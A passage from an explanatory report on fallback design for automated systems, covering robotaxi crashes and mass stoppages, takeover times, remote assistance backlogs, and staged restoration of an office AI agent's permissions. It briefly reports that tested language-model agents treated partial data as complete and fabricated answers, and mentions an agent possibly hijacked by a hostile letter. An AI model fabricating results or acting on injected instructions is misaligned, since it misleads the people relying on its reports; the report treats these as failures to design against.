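A refusal can delay a patient's treatment, and a car that stops for safety can cause a crash. Such harm often happens because the designers assumed, for example, that nobody would be under the car or that only one car would stop at a time.

### Acting on a wrong picture

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco. It stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which produced legal and engineering reports. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines these reports into one sequence of events.

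A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, at about 35 km/h, and the impact sent the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The times below start when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane. Braking now would avoid contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h and wrongly registers a side impact |
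| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 5.8 s | It detects wheel slip and enters a degraded mode |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. The pedestrian survived, with severe injuries.

The second movement was a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car had misjudged what it had hit and pulled over, which can be sensible after a minor side impact. Its body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to the car. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move, although the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. The investigators found no hardware or software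 failure, so a fallback triggered only by component failure would not have helped.

The car stopped dragging the pedestrian sooner because it reacted to a much cruder signal, wheel slip. The pedestrian's body held the car back and a front wheel spun, which the car detected without recognising the cause. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Wheel slip was useful because detecting it did not require identifying the object, the step that had failed. Designers can use such signals to stop any movement after a collision.

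Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation with a summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), which quotes Cruise as saying that a car with the new software would have remained stationary. Cruise had gone out of business by then.

Koopman recommends a stricter rule. A car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath, and a short wait for remote assistance is worthwhile. For illustration, suppose that waiting a minute in the lane has an expected harm of 2 units, and that moving with a person under the car does 1,000 units of harm. Waiting is then better if the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.2%, and a car that has just hit something it can't identify can seldom rule out a chance that small.

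Remote staff deciding whether a car may move also need live views of all sides and, ideally, of the space beneath it. The first clip that the Cruise car sent was three seconds long and showed only the collision. A longer one, which arrived three minutes after the impact, did not show the dragging. If no remote staff respond, the car should stay where it is unless that is clearly more dangerous, as it would be on a railway crossing.

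A car that stays put after a collision will sometimes block a lane over a harmless scrape. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may have been trying to avoid this, since its cars had already drawn heavy criticism for stopping in traffic.

### When every car stops at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026), while *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts it at 80 to 100. The article reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were.

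That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The police blamed a "system failure". Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link to the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its fix by 5 September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

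Other drivers rear-ended several of the stationary cars, though the police reported no injuries. Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers waited for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). One passenger told Wang's news outlet that the doors would open but the traffic was too heavy to get out safely. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

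Passengers' calls for help went very differently. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one passenger said the system cut off several emergency calls and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone. Another got through in little more than ten seconds and then left the car, according to FintecDaily.

China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. In *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July that the suspension had ended. Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts by early August, about four months after the failure. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart on simpler suburban roads. Some customers got rides easily, while others waited a long time and no car accepted their order.

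Fallbacks with a common cause can do far more harm than the same number of separate ones. Suppose a city has five recovery crews, each of which takes 20 minutes to clear a car. If 100 cars stop on different days, each waits 20 minutes. If they all stop together, the crews clear five cars every 20 minutes, so the last cars wait 400 minutes and the average wait is 210 minutes. Under the earlier illustrative formula for stopping in a lane, 1 + 2t, the average risk per stop rises from 41 to 421. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the crews can get through the traffic.

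Designers can prevent this by treating a lost connection differently from a lost ability to drive. A car without its cloud link can't get remote assistance, but its sensors, brakes and steering may still work. It could finish a simple trip or drive to a suitable stopping place using a map stored on board. The approval draft of China's new national standard, completed in June 2026, requires cars to handle a lost connection without relying on remote help, according to 凤凰网科技. A car should stop in its lane only when it can't safely do anything else.

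The designer also has to plan for all the cars looking for somewhere to stop at once. If 100 cars head for the same car park with 30 spaces, 70 of them will end up on the road outside. The operator can avoid this by giving each car its own list of places to stop in advance and updating the lists while the link still works.

Sometimes an operator will want to stop every car, for example if attackers may have taken over the cloud platform. The cars should then immediately stop accepting instructions from the platform, but they can still leave the road in an orderly way. An operator that can't tell hostile commands from genuine ones should not let the platform make every car stop in its lane.

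### Moving the risk to other people

In August 2026, Apollo Go added network failures, lost communications, hacking and power cuts to the known risks in its user terms. According to FintecDaily, customers accept these risks when they order a ride. Customers can do little to reduce the risks, and the drivers who ran into the stationary cars in Wuhan had not agreed to any terms.

A self-driving car's fallback can look safe if its designer counts only the risk to passengers. Suppose that stopping immediately carries 1 unit of risk for the passengers and 6 for everyone else, while continuing to a side street carries 3 for the passengers and 1 for everyone else. Stopping is safer for the passengers, but its total risk is 7 units, compared with 4 for continuing.

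#### Ambulances and fire crews

Emergency crews are especially exposed to this kind of harm because even a short delay can matter greatly. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the ambulance had to take another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. Local officials said the delay had no significant effect on patient care. Austin officials had trained for this situation, whereas officials in Dallas were still working out their procedures.

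A later case in Dallas is harder to judge. After a gas explosion at an apartment building, a police officer had to deal with a Waymo car and its remote assistance team. Waymo said the street remained clear and other vehicles passed "unimpeded" (KERA News, 2026). Even if that is true, the car took up an officer's time during an emergency.

In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. It listed cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and cones. Some of these are failures of normal driving rather than of a fallback. NHTSA rejected the view that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and classed the inability to handle them as a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design is inadequate even when nothing has broken.

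NHTSA said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the agency specified no penalties, although it threatened enforcement in the letter against developers who don't solve significant safety problems.

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to get authorisation before carrying passengers or goods without a human driver, under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company must state that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, and must give the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicles. The required statement doesn't cover where a vehicle will stop, so a car that halts in front of a fire station could still satisfy it.

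The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) can act against a company only if the company's vehicles operate in a way that could cause serious bodily injury, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Blocking an ambulance might meet this test if it put a patient's life at risk, but blocking ordinary traffic for an hour probably would not. Police can still enforce traffic law. Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026) reports that an Austin Fire official wants the rules to give emergency crews more authority to "take control" of the cars.

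Letting crews move a car is a good remedy because it works even if the car has misinterpreted the scene. In Austin, this required a steering wheel and an officer who knew how to use the manual mode. A vehicle without a steering wheel would need another control, such as a brake release that lets crews push it. The control should also work without a network connection.

A workable rule can reconcile moving out of an ambulance's way with staying still after a collision. A car may clear the lane by itself if it has detected no contact and has a clear view of its path. After any contact, somebody who can see around and under the car should decide whether to move it.

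#### What a list of incidents can show

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects 11 public reports of automated vehicles causing trouble by stopping or by failing to respond to people. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

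The survey sorts the incidents by whether the weakness lay in perceiving the scene, planning a response or controlling the vehicle. The catalogue is useful, but some of the cases don't involve a fallback, such as a car driving at night without headlights and a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

Tandon and colleagues argue that cars need to cooperate with people instead of simply stopping when they are unsure. They review several ways of doing this:

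| Proposed remedy | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising gestures | Let a police officer wave the car through | Tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions |
| Understanding spoken instructions | Let somebody tell the car where to pull over | Instructions can be incomplete or contradictory |
| Digital data on roadworks and kerbs | Warn the car of closures and unsuitable stopping places | Coverage is patchy, and some kerb data are updated only quarterly |
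| Remote guidance or driving | Let a person resolve a confusing scene | It needs a fast, reliable connection |

One gesture system in the survey recognized gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to do so. If its errors were independent, it would get ten gestures in a row right only about 74% of the time. Smoke and darkness could lower its accuracy. The car also has to check that the person signaling has the authority to direct it, or anyone in a bright jacket could redirect it. Remote guidance would have helped little in Wuhan if the lost cloud link was the problem.

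The survey can't show how often stopping fails, because it doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble. Eleven bad outcomes would be alarming in 100 stops but not in a million. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

When a self-driving car stops as a fallback, it reduces the immediate risk of a crash, but public reports show almost none of this benefit. Suppose that cars make 10,000 fallback stops in a year, that carrying on would have injured somebody in 100 of those cases, and that the stops themselves injure five people. A list of incidents would include the five injuries but not the 100 that the stops prevented. A company that responded by making its cars stop less often could easily do more harm than good.

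The Cruise case supports this argument, because the car caused further harm by moving again after it had stopped. Austin's records are less informative. According to The Texas Tribune, the city logged 230 problems with self-driving cars from 2023 to early 2026, but only two collisions involving them in 2024, when the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes. Federal figures show more collisions, though still fewer than two dozen. We can't calculate crash rates from these numbers without knowing how far self-driving cars and other vehicles drove, and the numbers don't isolate the effect of stopping.

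It makes sense to keep the stop but improve where and how it happens. To tell whether a change works, an operator would need to record every fallback, including how long the vehicle stood still, whom it delayed and what would probably have happened if it had kept going.

### Failing open

Some fallbacks do harm because they don't stop anything. When a check is unavailable, a system that fails open carries on as though the check had succeeded, while one that fails closed blocks the action.

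Programmers can easily make software fail open by accident. Suppose a program sends each refund request to a fraud detection service and holds the refund only if the service flags it as suspicious. When the service is down, it flags nothing, so the program pays every refund unchecked, and customers notice nothing wrong.

The harm a fallback causes depends partly on who knows about the failure. Suppose a shop receives 500 refund claims an hour, each for £50, and 1% are fraudulent. If its fraud check is down for two hours, failing open (approving every claim) would lose £500 to ten fraudulent claims, while failing closed (holding every claim) would delay 990 honest customers. But if a criminal notices or causes the outage and submits another 1,000 false claims, failing open would lose a further £50,000. The shop could instead pay small refunds to established customers, up to a total of £2,000,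 and hold the rest. Some honest customers would still get their refunds, and the shop would lose at most £2,000 to fraud, even during an attack.

Failing open is sometimes right. The passenger in Wuhan who got out could open the car door despite the network failure. A door that needed a remote server's approval to unlock could trap people in a fire. The designer has to compare the harm of allowing an unchecked action with the harm of blocking it, and the better choice may differ for two functions of the same machine.

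#### Inventing a missing value

A program may also replace missing data with a value that looks real. Suppose a greenhouse controller switches on the heater when the temperature falls below 15°C. The sensor cable breaks, and the software records the missing reading as 0. The heater then runs continuously and may kill the plants. If the software instead keeps using the last reading, 18°C, the heater stays off and a frost may kill them.

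The remedy is to record the reading as missing and give the controller a separate rule for that case. The controller could run the heater at a low, fixed setting and alert the owner, while an independent thermostat prevents overheating. Language model agents need a similar rule, because the ones Kaynar and colleagues tested often treated partial data as complete. A program should not be able to mistakenly use a value marked as missing in a calculation.

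#### Retrying without end

The retries that overload a struggling service can also stop it from recovering after an outage. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. It goes down for a minute, and every program that gets no answer retries once a second. By the end of the minute, 48,000 programs are retrying. When the service comes back, it receives 48 times as many requests as it can handle and may well fail again.

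Programs can avoid this by waiting longer after each failure and adding a random delay, so they don't all retry at the same time. The service can then use its spare capacity of 200 requests a second to clear the backlog, which takes at least four minutes. Each program also needs a limit on its attempts, like the three retries in the office agent's contract.

### A checklist for designers

Designers can ask four questions about each fallback before they release it, and again whenever they change its trigger.

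| Question | What to examine | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What does the fallback assume about the surroundings? | How the system confirms each assumption, such as a clear path or an accurate reading | It acts after an event that it has not identified |
| What does it share with the failed part? | Sensors, power, networks, logins, software and support staff | The same failure starts the fallback and cuts off help |
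| Who bears its risk? | Harm to users, bystanders, emergency crews and other businesses | The operator records only its own losses |
| What if every unit does it at once? | The effect on roads, staff and outside services | The plan works only if failures happen one at a time |

The office agent's read-only mode shows how to use the list. The mode relies on the records still being accurate, so the designer should check whether the fault could have corrupted them. If the mode shares a login service with the staff who take over, the staff need another way in. Delays could harm customers, some of whom may urgently need a refund. If 200 agents go into read-only mode together and each passes five unfinished jobs to staff, ten people spending five minutes on each job will need more than eight hours to finish them. The agents should therefore mark the urgent jobs before handing them over.

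## Calling on people, and returning to normal operation

Many fallbacks end with a request for human help. That works only if the person can act in time and understands the system's current state. The designer also has to plan for requests that nobody answers and for the system's return to normal operation.

### Handing over to someone on the spot

A driver who has been reading or watching a video needs time to take over from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how long this takes. In one analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds from the car's request to their first deliberate action. Researchers usually define that action as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

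The average is a poor guide to how much time a car should allow, because a few drivers are very slow. Suppose nine drivers take 2 seconds each and the tenth takes 12. The average is 3 seconds, but a car that allows 5 seconds still gives one driver in ten too little time. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They warn against allowing more time for everyone, since drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

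A quick reaction doesn't mean the driver has understood the situation. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, gave 118 people eight seconds to deal with a stationary vehicle in their lane while two faster cars approached in the next one. The nearer car entered the blind spot after three seconds, so drivers who looked late could not see it. In an earlier study of a similar situation, 59% of drivers had a collision. The best predictors of success were spatial memory, hand-eye coordination and yearly mileage, but the model that used them was right only 71% of the time. If about 59% crashed again, predicting a crash for everybody would have been right about 59% of the time.

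Some cars give much less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real cars left their lane only about half a second after asking the driver to take over.

A car that can stop by itself should make it less important how quickly the driver responds, but drivers don't always let it stop. Under UN Regulation 157, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, and from 130 km/h it comes to rest after about 19 seconds. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, tested two such manoeuvres with drivers in a simulator. About 64% of drivers in one experiment and 73% in another intervened at least once, although the car would have stopped safely without them. Most wanted to overtake the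 obstacle instead of stopping behind it, and four drivers in the first experiment crashed while doing so.

Karakaya disabled the pedals, but not the steering wheel, for half the drivers in that experiment. These drivers intervened about as often as the others and got into more dangerous situations, because they could force the car into the next lane but then couldn't brake or accelerate. A head-up display that recommended what to do worked better. It didn't reduce the number of drivers who intervened, but the share of them who went left despite traffic in that lane fell from 70% to 21%.

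### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight computers could no longer rely on the readings, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a degraded mode. In alternate law, the computers no longer prevented the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings would stall and lose much of their lift.

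Withdrawing the protection was defensible, since a protection that acts on false airspeeds can be dangerous too. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The other pilot had read "alternate law" aloud, yet neither acted as though the aircraft could now stall. The investigators thought the pilot at the controls might have shared a common belief that it couldn't.

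The stall warning made matters worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot rightly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although usable airspeed readings had returned within about a minute.

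The cockpit display showed the loss of protection among several other messages, but it had no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, which had caused everything else. Whoever takes over needs to know what the system has lost, what still works and what to do next, preferably in that order and without having to work it out from a list of alarms.

| | Airliner with blocked speed probes | Records agent stopped in the middle of a migration |
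|---|---|---|
| What is lost | Airspeed, autopilot and stall protection | The permission service, and so all writing |
| What still works | Engines, control surfaces and the display of nose angle | The old database, which is complete |
| What to do next | Hold the nose angle and engine power given in the checklist | Confirm that the app is back on the old database |

A message about a fallback mode needs to state the mode's consequences as well as its name. An expert can tell from "alternate law" or "read only" what has changed, but a person under pressure may remember the name and forget what it implies, whereas "the aircraft can stall" is harder to misread.

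### Asking for help from a distance

A remote assistant starts with even less knowledge of the situation than a driver. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's assistants don't watch its cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, and the car can reject the response. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took a minute, they could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour.

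Connection delay matters less in remote assistance than in remote driving. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its assistants abroad, during which a car at 40 km/h travels under 3 metres. The wait for a free assistant can be hundreds of times longer.

Outsiders can't tell how close any company is to running out of assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into seven developers, found that none would disclose how often people step in. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after an assistant gave the car wrong information. Cars should therefore check advice against their own sensors, as they would check one sensor against another.

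### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in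 groups.

At least 63 cars were stuck until someone retrieved them by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge had overwhelmed both the people answering the cars and the people who were supposed to deal with the consequences.

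The number of stalled cars is less certain. SFCTA says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, which seems more likely because one car could stop several times.

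Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith raised this possibility too in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but had not asked Waymo whether it had a backup to the mobile networks. He also suggested that the assistants might have been reachable but unable to offer any advice the cars would accept. The drawback of letting a car reject advice is that assistants can't help a car that is too strict about what it accepts.

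Third, Smith suggested that Waymo sorted, queued and assigned requests poorly, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have had to free one car before another could move, and a system that treats each request separately would not account for this.

Waymo's account fits the third suggestion best, though a backlog doesn't rule out some lost connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo has since set up a system to prioritise requests, and it can now tell the whole fleet about an outage so cars don't have to send a request at every dark signal. But it declined to tell city supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many assistants it has for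 each car. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had earlier told state regulators such details were trade secrets.

Stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The mayor then asked for statewide standards on how automated vehicles should behave during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

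### How a queue gets out of hand

A workable system can fail quickly. Suppose a city has 1,000 cars and 40 assistants, and each request takes one minute. The assistants can handle 2,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so the assistants are busy only 42% of the time.

In a blackout, each car might send 12 requests an hour. The assistants would then receive 12,000 requests an hour and still handle 2,400, so the backlog would grow by 9,600 an hour. To keep up, the company would need 200 assistants, five times as many as it has on duty.

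In practice the queue stops growing, but only because a car waiting for an answer makes no new requests. Suppose each car drives for five minutes between an answer and its next request. The 40 assistants answer 40 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 25 minutes. It drives for five minutes and stands still for 20. At any moment, 800 cars are therefore stationary, many of them at junctions.

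Sorting requests by priority helps the cars that matter most. If requests were handled in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire station would wait about 19 minutes for an assistant, like any other car. A priority rule could move it to the front, but a car parked at the kerb would then wait longer. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes a tool for this that uses short messages from vehicles to identify which ones are likely to need an operator and explain why. Sorting doesn't add capacity, though, so 800 cars would still be stopped.

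A better remedy is to answer identical requests together. If an average of ten cars send requests about each dark junction, and an assistant can answer all ten at once, the 12,000 requests become 1,200, half of what the assistants can handle. But one wrong answer then affects ten cars, so each car still has to check for pedestrians and cross traffic itself.

### When nobody answers

Hiring more assistants can't guarantee that someone will answer. The events that produce the most requests, such as earthquakes and power cuts, may also disable the phone network or keep staff from getting to work. A fallback therefore has to remain safe even if no one answers, though a person's help can improve the outcome or get the system moving sooner.

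A car that stops at a dark junction before requesting confirmation is already blocking traffic. If it sends the request 100 metres before the junction, at 40 km/h, there are nine seconds for an answer to arrive. If none does, the car should pull in at the last suitable place before the junction, or cross cautiously if it can do so safely without help. Under the illustrative formulas for stopping places, waiting 20 minutes has a risk of 41 in the lane and 7 on the shoulder.

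Several developers told Markey's office that if their cars can't get a timely answer, they will reach a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside. The office notes in its report that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice. According to Smith, if a car just pauses in a live lane, which a human driver would not do, its system arguably belongs at Level 3 because it depends on a person for its fallback.

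The rule applies to software agents too. Suppose an agent puts the customer app into maintenance mode at 2 a.m. and then requests approval for the next step. If nobody sees the request until 8 a.m., the app is offline for six hours. The agent should get approval before taking the app offline. If a request expires, the tool server should treat it as refused and release any locks the agent holds. Approvals should expire too, because a deletion that was safe at 2 a.m. may not be safe after staff have started work.

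### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most research on minimal risk manoeuvres doesn't cover what happens after the car stops. Kröger and Brettin examine this for privately owned cars with a remote operator. The operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place, such as the next exit.

The right choice depends on why the car stopped. Kröger and Brettin sort nearly thirty such reasons into three groups: failures and changed conditions during normal operation, reaching the limits of the operational design domain (ODD), and events the designers did not consider. If heavy rain stopped the car and the rain has ended, it may be able to continue. If a power supply has failed, the car might still drive, but without a backup.

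The choice also depends on where the car is. The operator has a strong reason to move a car stopped in a motorway lane, but may reasonably leave a working car on the hard shoulder, because merging into fast traffic from a standstill can be riskier than waiting. Moving the car is also dangerous because the connection might drop partway, the fault might make the car swerve, or other drivers might not expect a stationary car to start moving. Human drivers don't handle this well either. In Karakaya's simulator, most of those who set off again after a stop pulled into the middle lane at low speed, when they could have used the hard shoulder to pass the obstacle.

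Suppose a car has stopped on the shoulder and a tow truck is an hour away. Let r be the probability that the cause is still present. In illustrative units of risk:

| Option | Risk |
|---|---|
| Stay for 60 minutes | 6 |
| Rejoin traffic | 4 + 50r |
| Limp along the shoulder to the next exit | 5 + 5r |

Rejoining is best if r is below about 2%, limping is best between 2% and 20%, and staying is best above 20%. An operator who is only "fairly sure" that the fault has gone should therefore not send the car back into fast traffic. In a live lane, where an hour's wait might carry a risk of 120, rejoining or limping would be better than staying, even if the fault were certain to remain.

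To see what operators would face, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of the reasons. Each tree starts with a cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. In most cases the car could reach a minimal risk condition safely, but in some it would have kept driving outside its design or the traffic rules. Many branches ended with the car returning to the road for a while, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with no more than eight people. Their branches have no probabilities, so the trees show what can happen but not how often.

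The operator may have to make these decisions after sitting idle for hours, using data from a car that might be faulty. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely at first.

Kröger and Brettin found that regulation offers operators little help. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is no longer present. German and Swiss rules add that the operator must check the manoeuvres the car proposes. But they found nothing on what to do if the cause can't be removed, or if the car has only partly lost its abilities. The EU leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual. More detailed rules would be useful for these cases, since operators are most likely to need guidance in them.

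#### Confirming that the cause has gone

Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it can be to confirm that a system is ready to return to normal operation. After videos appeared in May 2026 of its cars driving erratically through freeway construction zones, Waymo withdrew from freeways and updated its software to handle closures and construction better. On 30 July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the service was about to return after a six-week recall. On 17 November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways. Waymo attributed the stoppage to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

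The second set of problems may have had a different cause from the first. Either way, fixing the known faults was not enough to show that the cars could handle construction zones. Waymo could have returned more gradually, for instance by allowing cars on to freeways only where it knew of no roadworks.

### Giving an agent its permissions back

A software agent can return to normal in stages, which a car merging into fast traffic can't easily do. Suppose the office agent has been in read-only mode because its permission service failed. Before restoring anything, staff need to confirm that the service works. They should send it requests that it ought to refuse, because a broken service that approves everything would pass a test that only checked whether it responds.

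Next, they have to account for what changed during the fallback. Customers may have moved house, staff may have paid some refunds by hand, and half-finished jobs may refer to records that no longer exist. The agent should reload its data and discard old plans before it resumes writing.

The AI system can then regain its capabilities in roughly the reverse of the order a designer would remove them. The totals below use the illustrative scores from the original ranking.

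| Stage | Capability restored | Total usefulness | Total harm | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (read only) | 30 | 2 | The permission service passes its tests |
| 1 | Draft replies | 60 | 5 | Staff find the drafts as good as before the fault |
| 2 | Edit records | 73 | 15 | Staff check the first 100 edits |
| 3 | Send outside email | 88 | 35 | A day passes without a wrong message |
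| 4 | Issue refunds | 98 | 60 | The payments match the claims |
| 5 | Delete records | 100 | 100 | |

The first two stages restore 43 points of usefulness and add only 13 of harm, so staff can move through them quickly. The last stage adds 2 points of usefulness and 40 of harm, so staff might reasonably leave deletion switched off or permanently require approval for it.

A backlog can make the return more dangerous than normal operation. If the agent has 1,000 refunds waiting and pays them all in the first minute, a remaining fault would affect every refund before anybody noticed. A limit of 20 an hour at first would give staff time to check. With 200 agents, the operator can restore five, then 50, then the rest. If a stage goes wrong, the agent should go back to the previous one, and moving forward should require stronger evidence than going back.

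If the fallback began because an attacker may have hijacked the agent, staff should also issue new credentials and start a new session without the hostile letter in the agent's context.

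## Testing a fallback and judging whether it is good enough

Designers need to test a fallback in several ways, beginning with a review on paper and continuing after release. Testing one car at a time, for example, would not have revealed how long San Francisco's emergency dispatchers would wait on hold during the blackout.

### Tests before release

A design review can find causes of failure that the main system and its fallback share before anyone builds the system. Reviewers list everything the fallback needs, such as power, sensors, logins and staff, and ask whether the fault that triggers the fallback could also disable any of them.

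Suppose the main system fails on 1 trip in 1,000, and the fallback, tested on its own, fails 1 time in 100. If the two fail independently, both fail on 1 trip in 100,000. But if 5% of the main system's failures also disable the fallback, both fail on about 6 trips in 100,000. Making the fallback ten times more reliable in its own tests would only reduce those 6 trips to about 5, while removing the shared cause would reduce them to 1.

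A review covers only the dependencies its reviewers know about. PocketOS hadn't realised how much its access token allowed, so a review of its plans would probably have missed the danger.

Simulation lets engineers inject faults that would be too dangerous or too slow to cause in a real system. They can disable a sensor at every point on a bend, or interrupt the records agent before and after each step of its migration. They can also combine faults. Twenty faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far too many to try on a real car.

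A simulation can't reveal effects that its model leaves out, such as wheel slip in the robot that Jäger and colleagues tested, so engineers need to repeat some simulated tests on the real system. 刘 (2026) reports in *从“证明能开”到“证明安全”！首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标报批* that the June 2026 draft of China's national standard requires manufacturers to check that their simulations agree with tests on real vehicles. If a car takes 46 metres to stop when the simulation predicted 40, any simulated stop at that speed with less than 6 metres to spare should count as a failure.

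Testers can unplug a sensor, cut a radio link or revoke a login on the real system. They should check both whether the system changed mode and what it can no longer do. When the office agent is in read-only mode, a test program should try to delete a dummy record using every login the agent could reach. Testers should also include faults that raise no error, such as partial data, which led agents to fabricate answers more often than explicit errors did.

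If the fallback depends on a user, the choice of test users matters too. The European Commission proposed, as guidance for the new UN rules, that test users should resemble the system's likely users and should not all be engineers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

Separate tests can miss a dangerous combination. Beijing's draft specification for test tracks has one section on emergency avoidance and minimal risk strategies and another on communication between the vehicle and the cloud. To check for a repeat of the Wuhan stoppage, a tester would have to cut the cloud link while the car was driving and see where it stopped. Even then, testing one car on a track can't show what happens when a hundred cars lose the link.

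### Drills and monitoring

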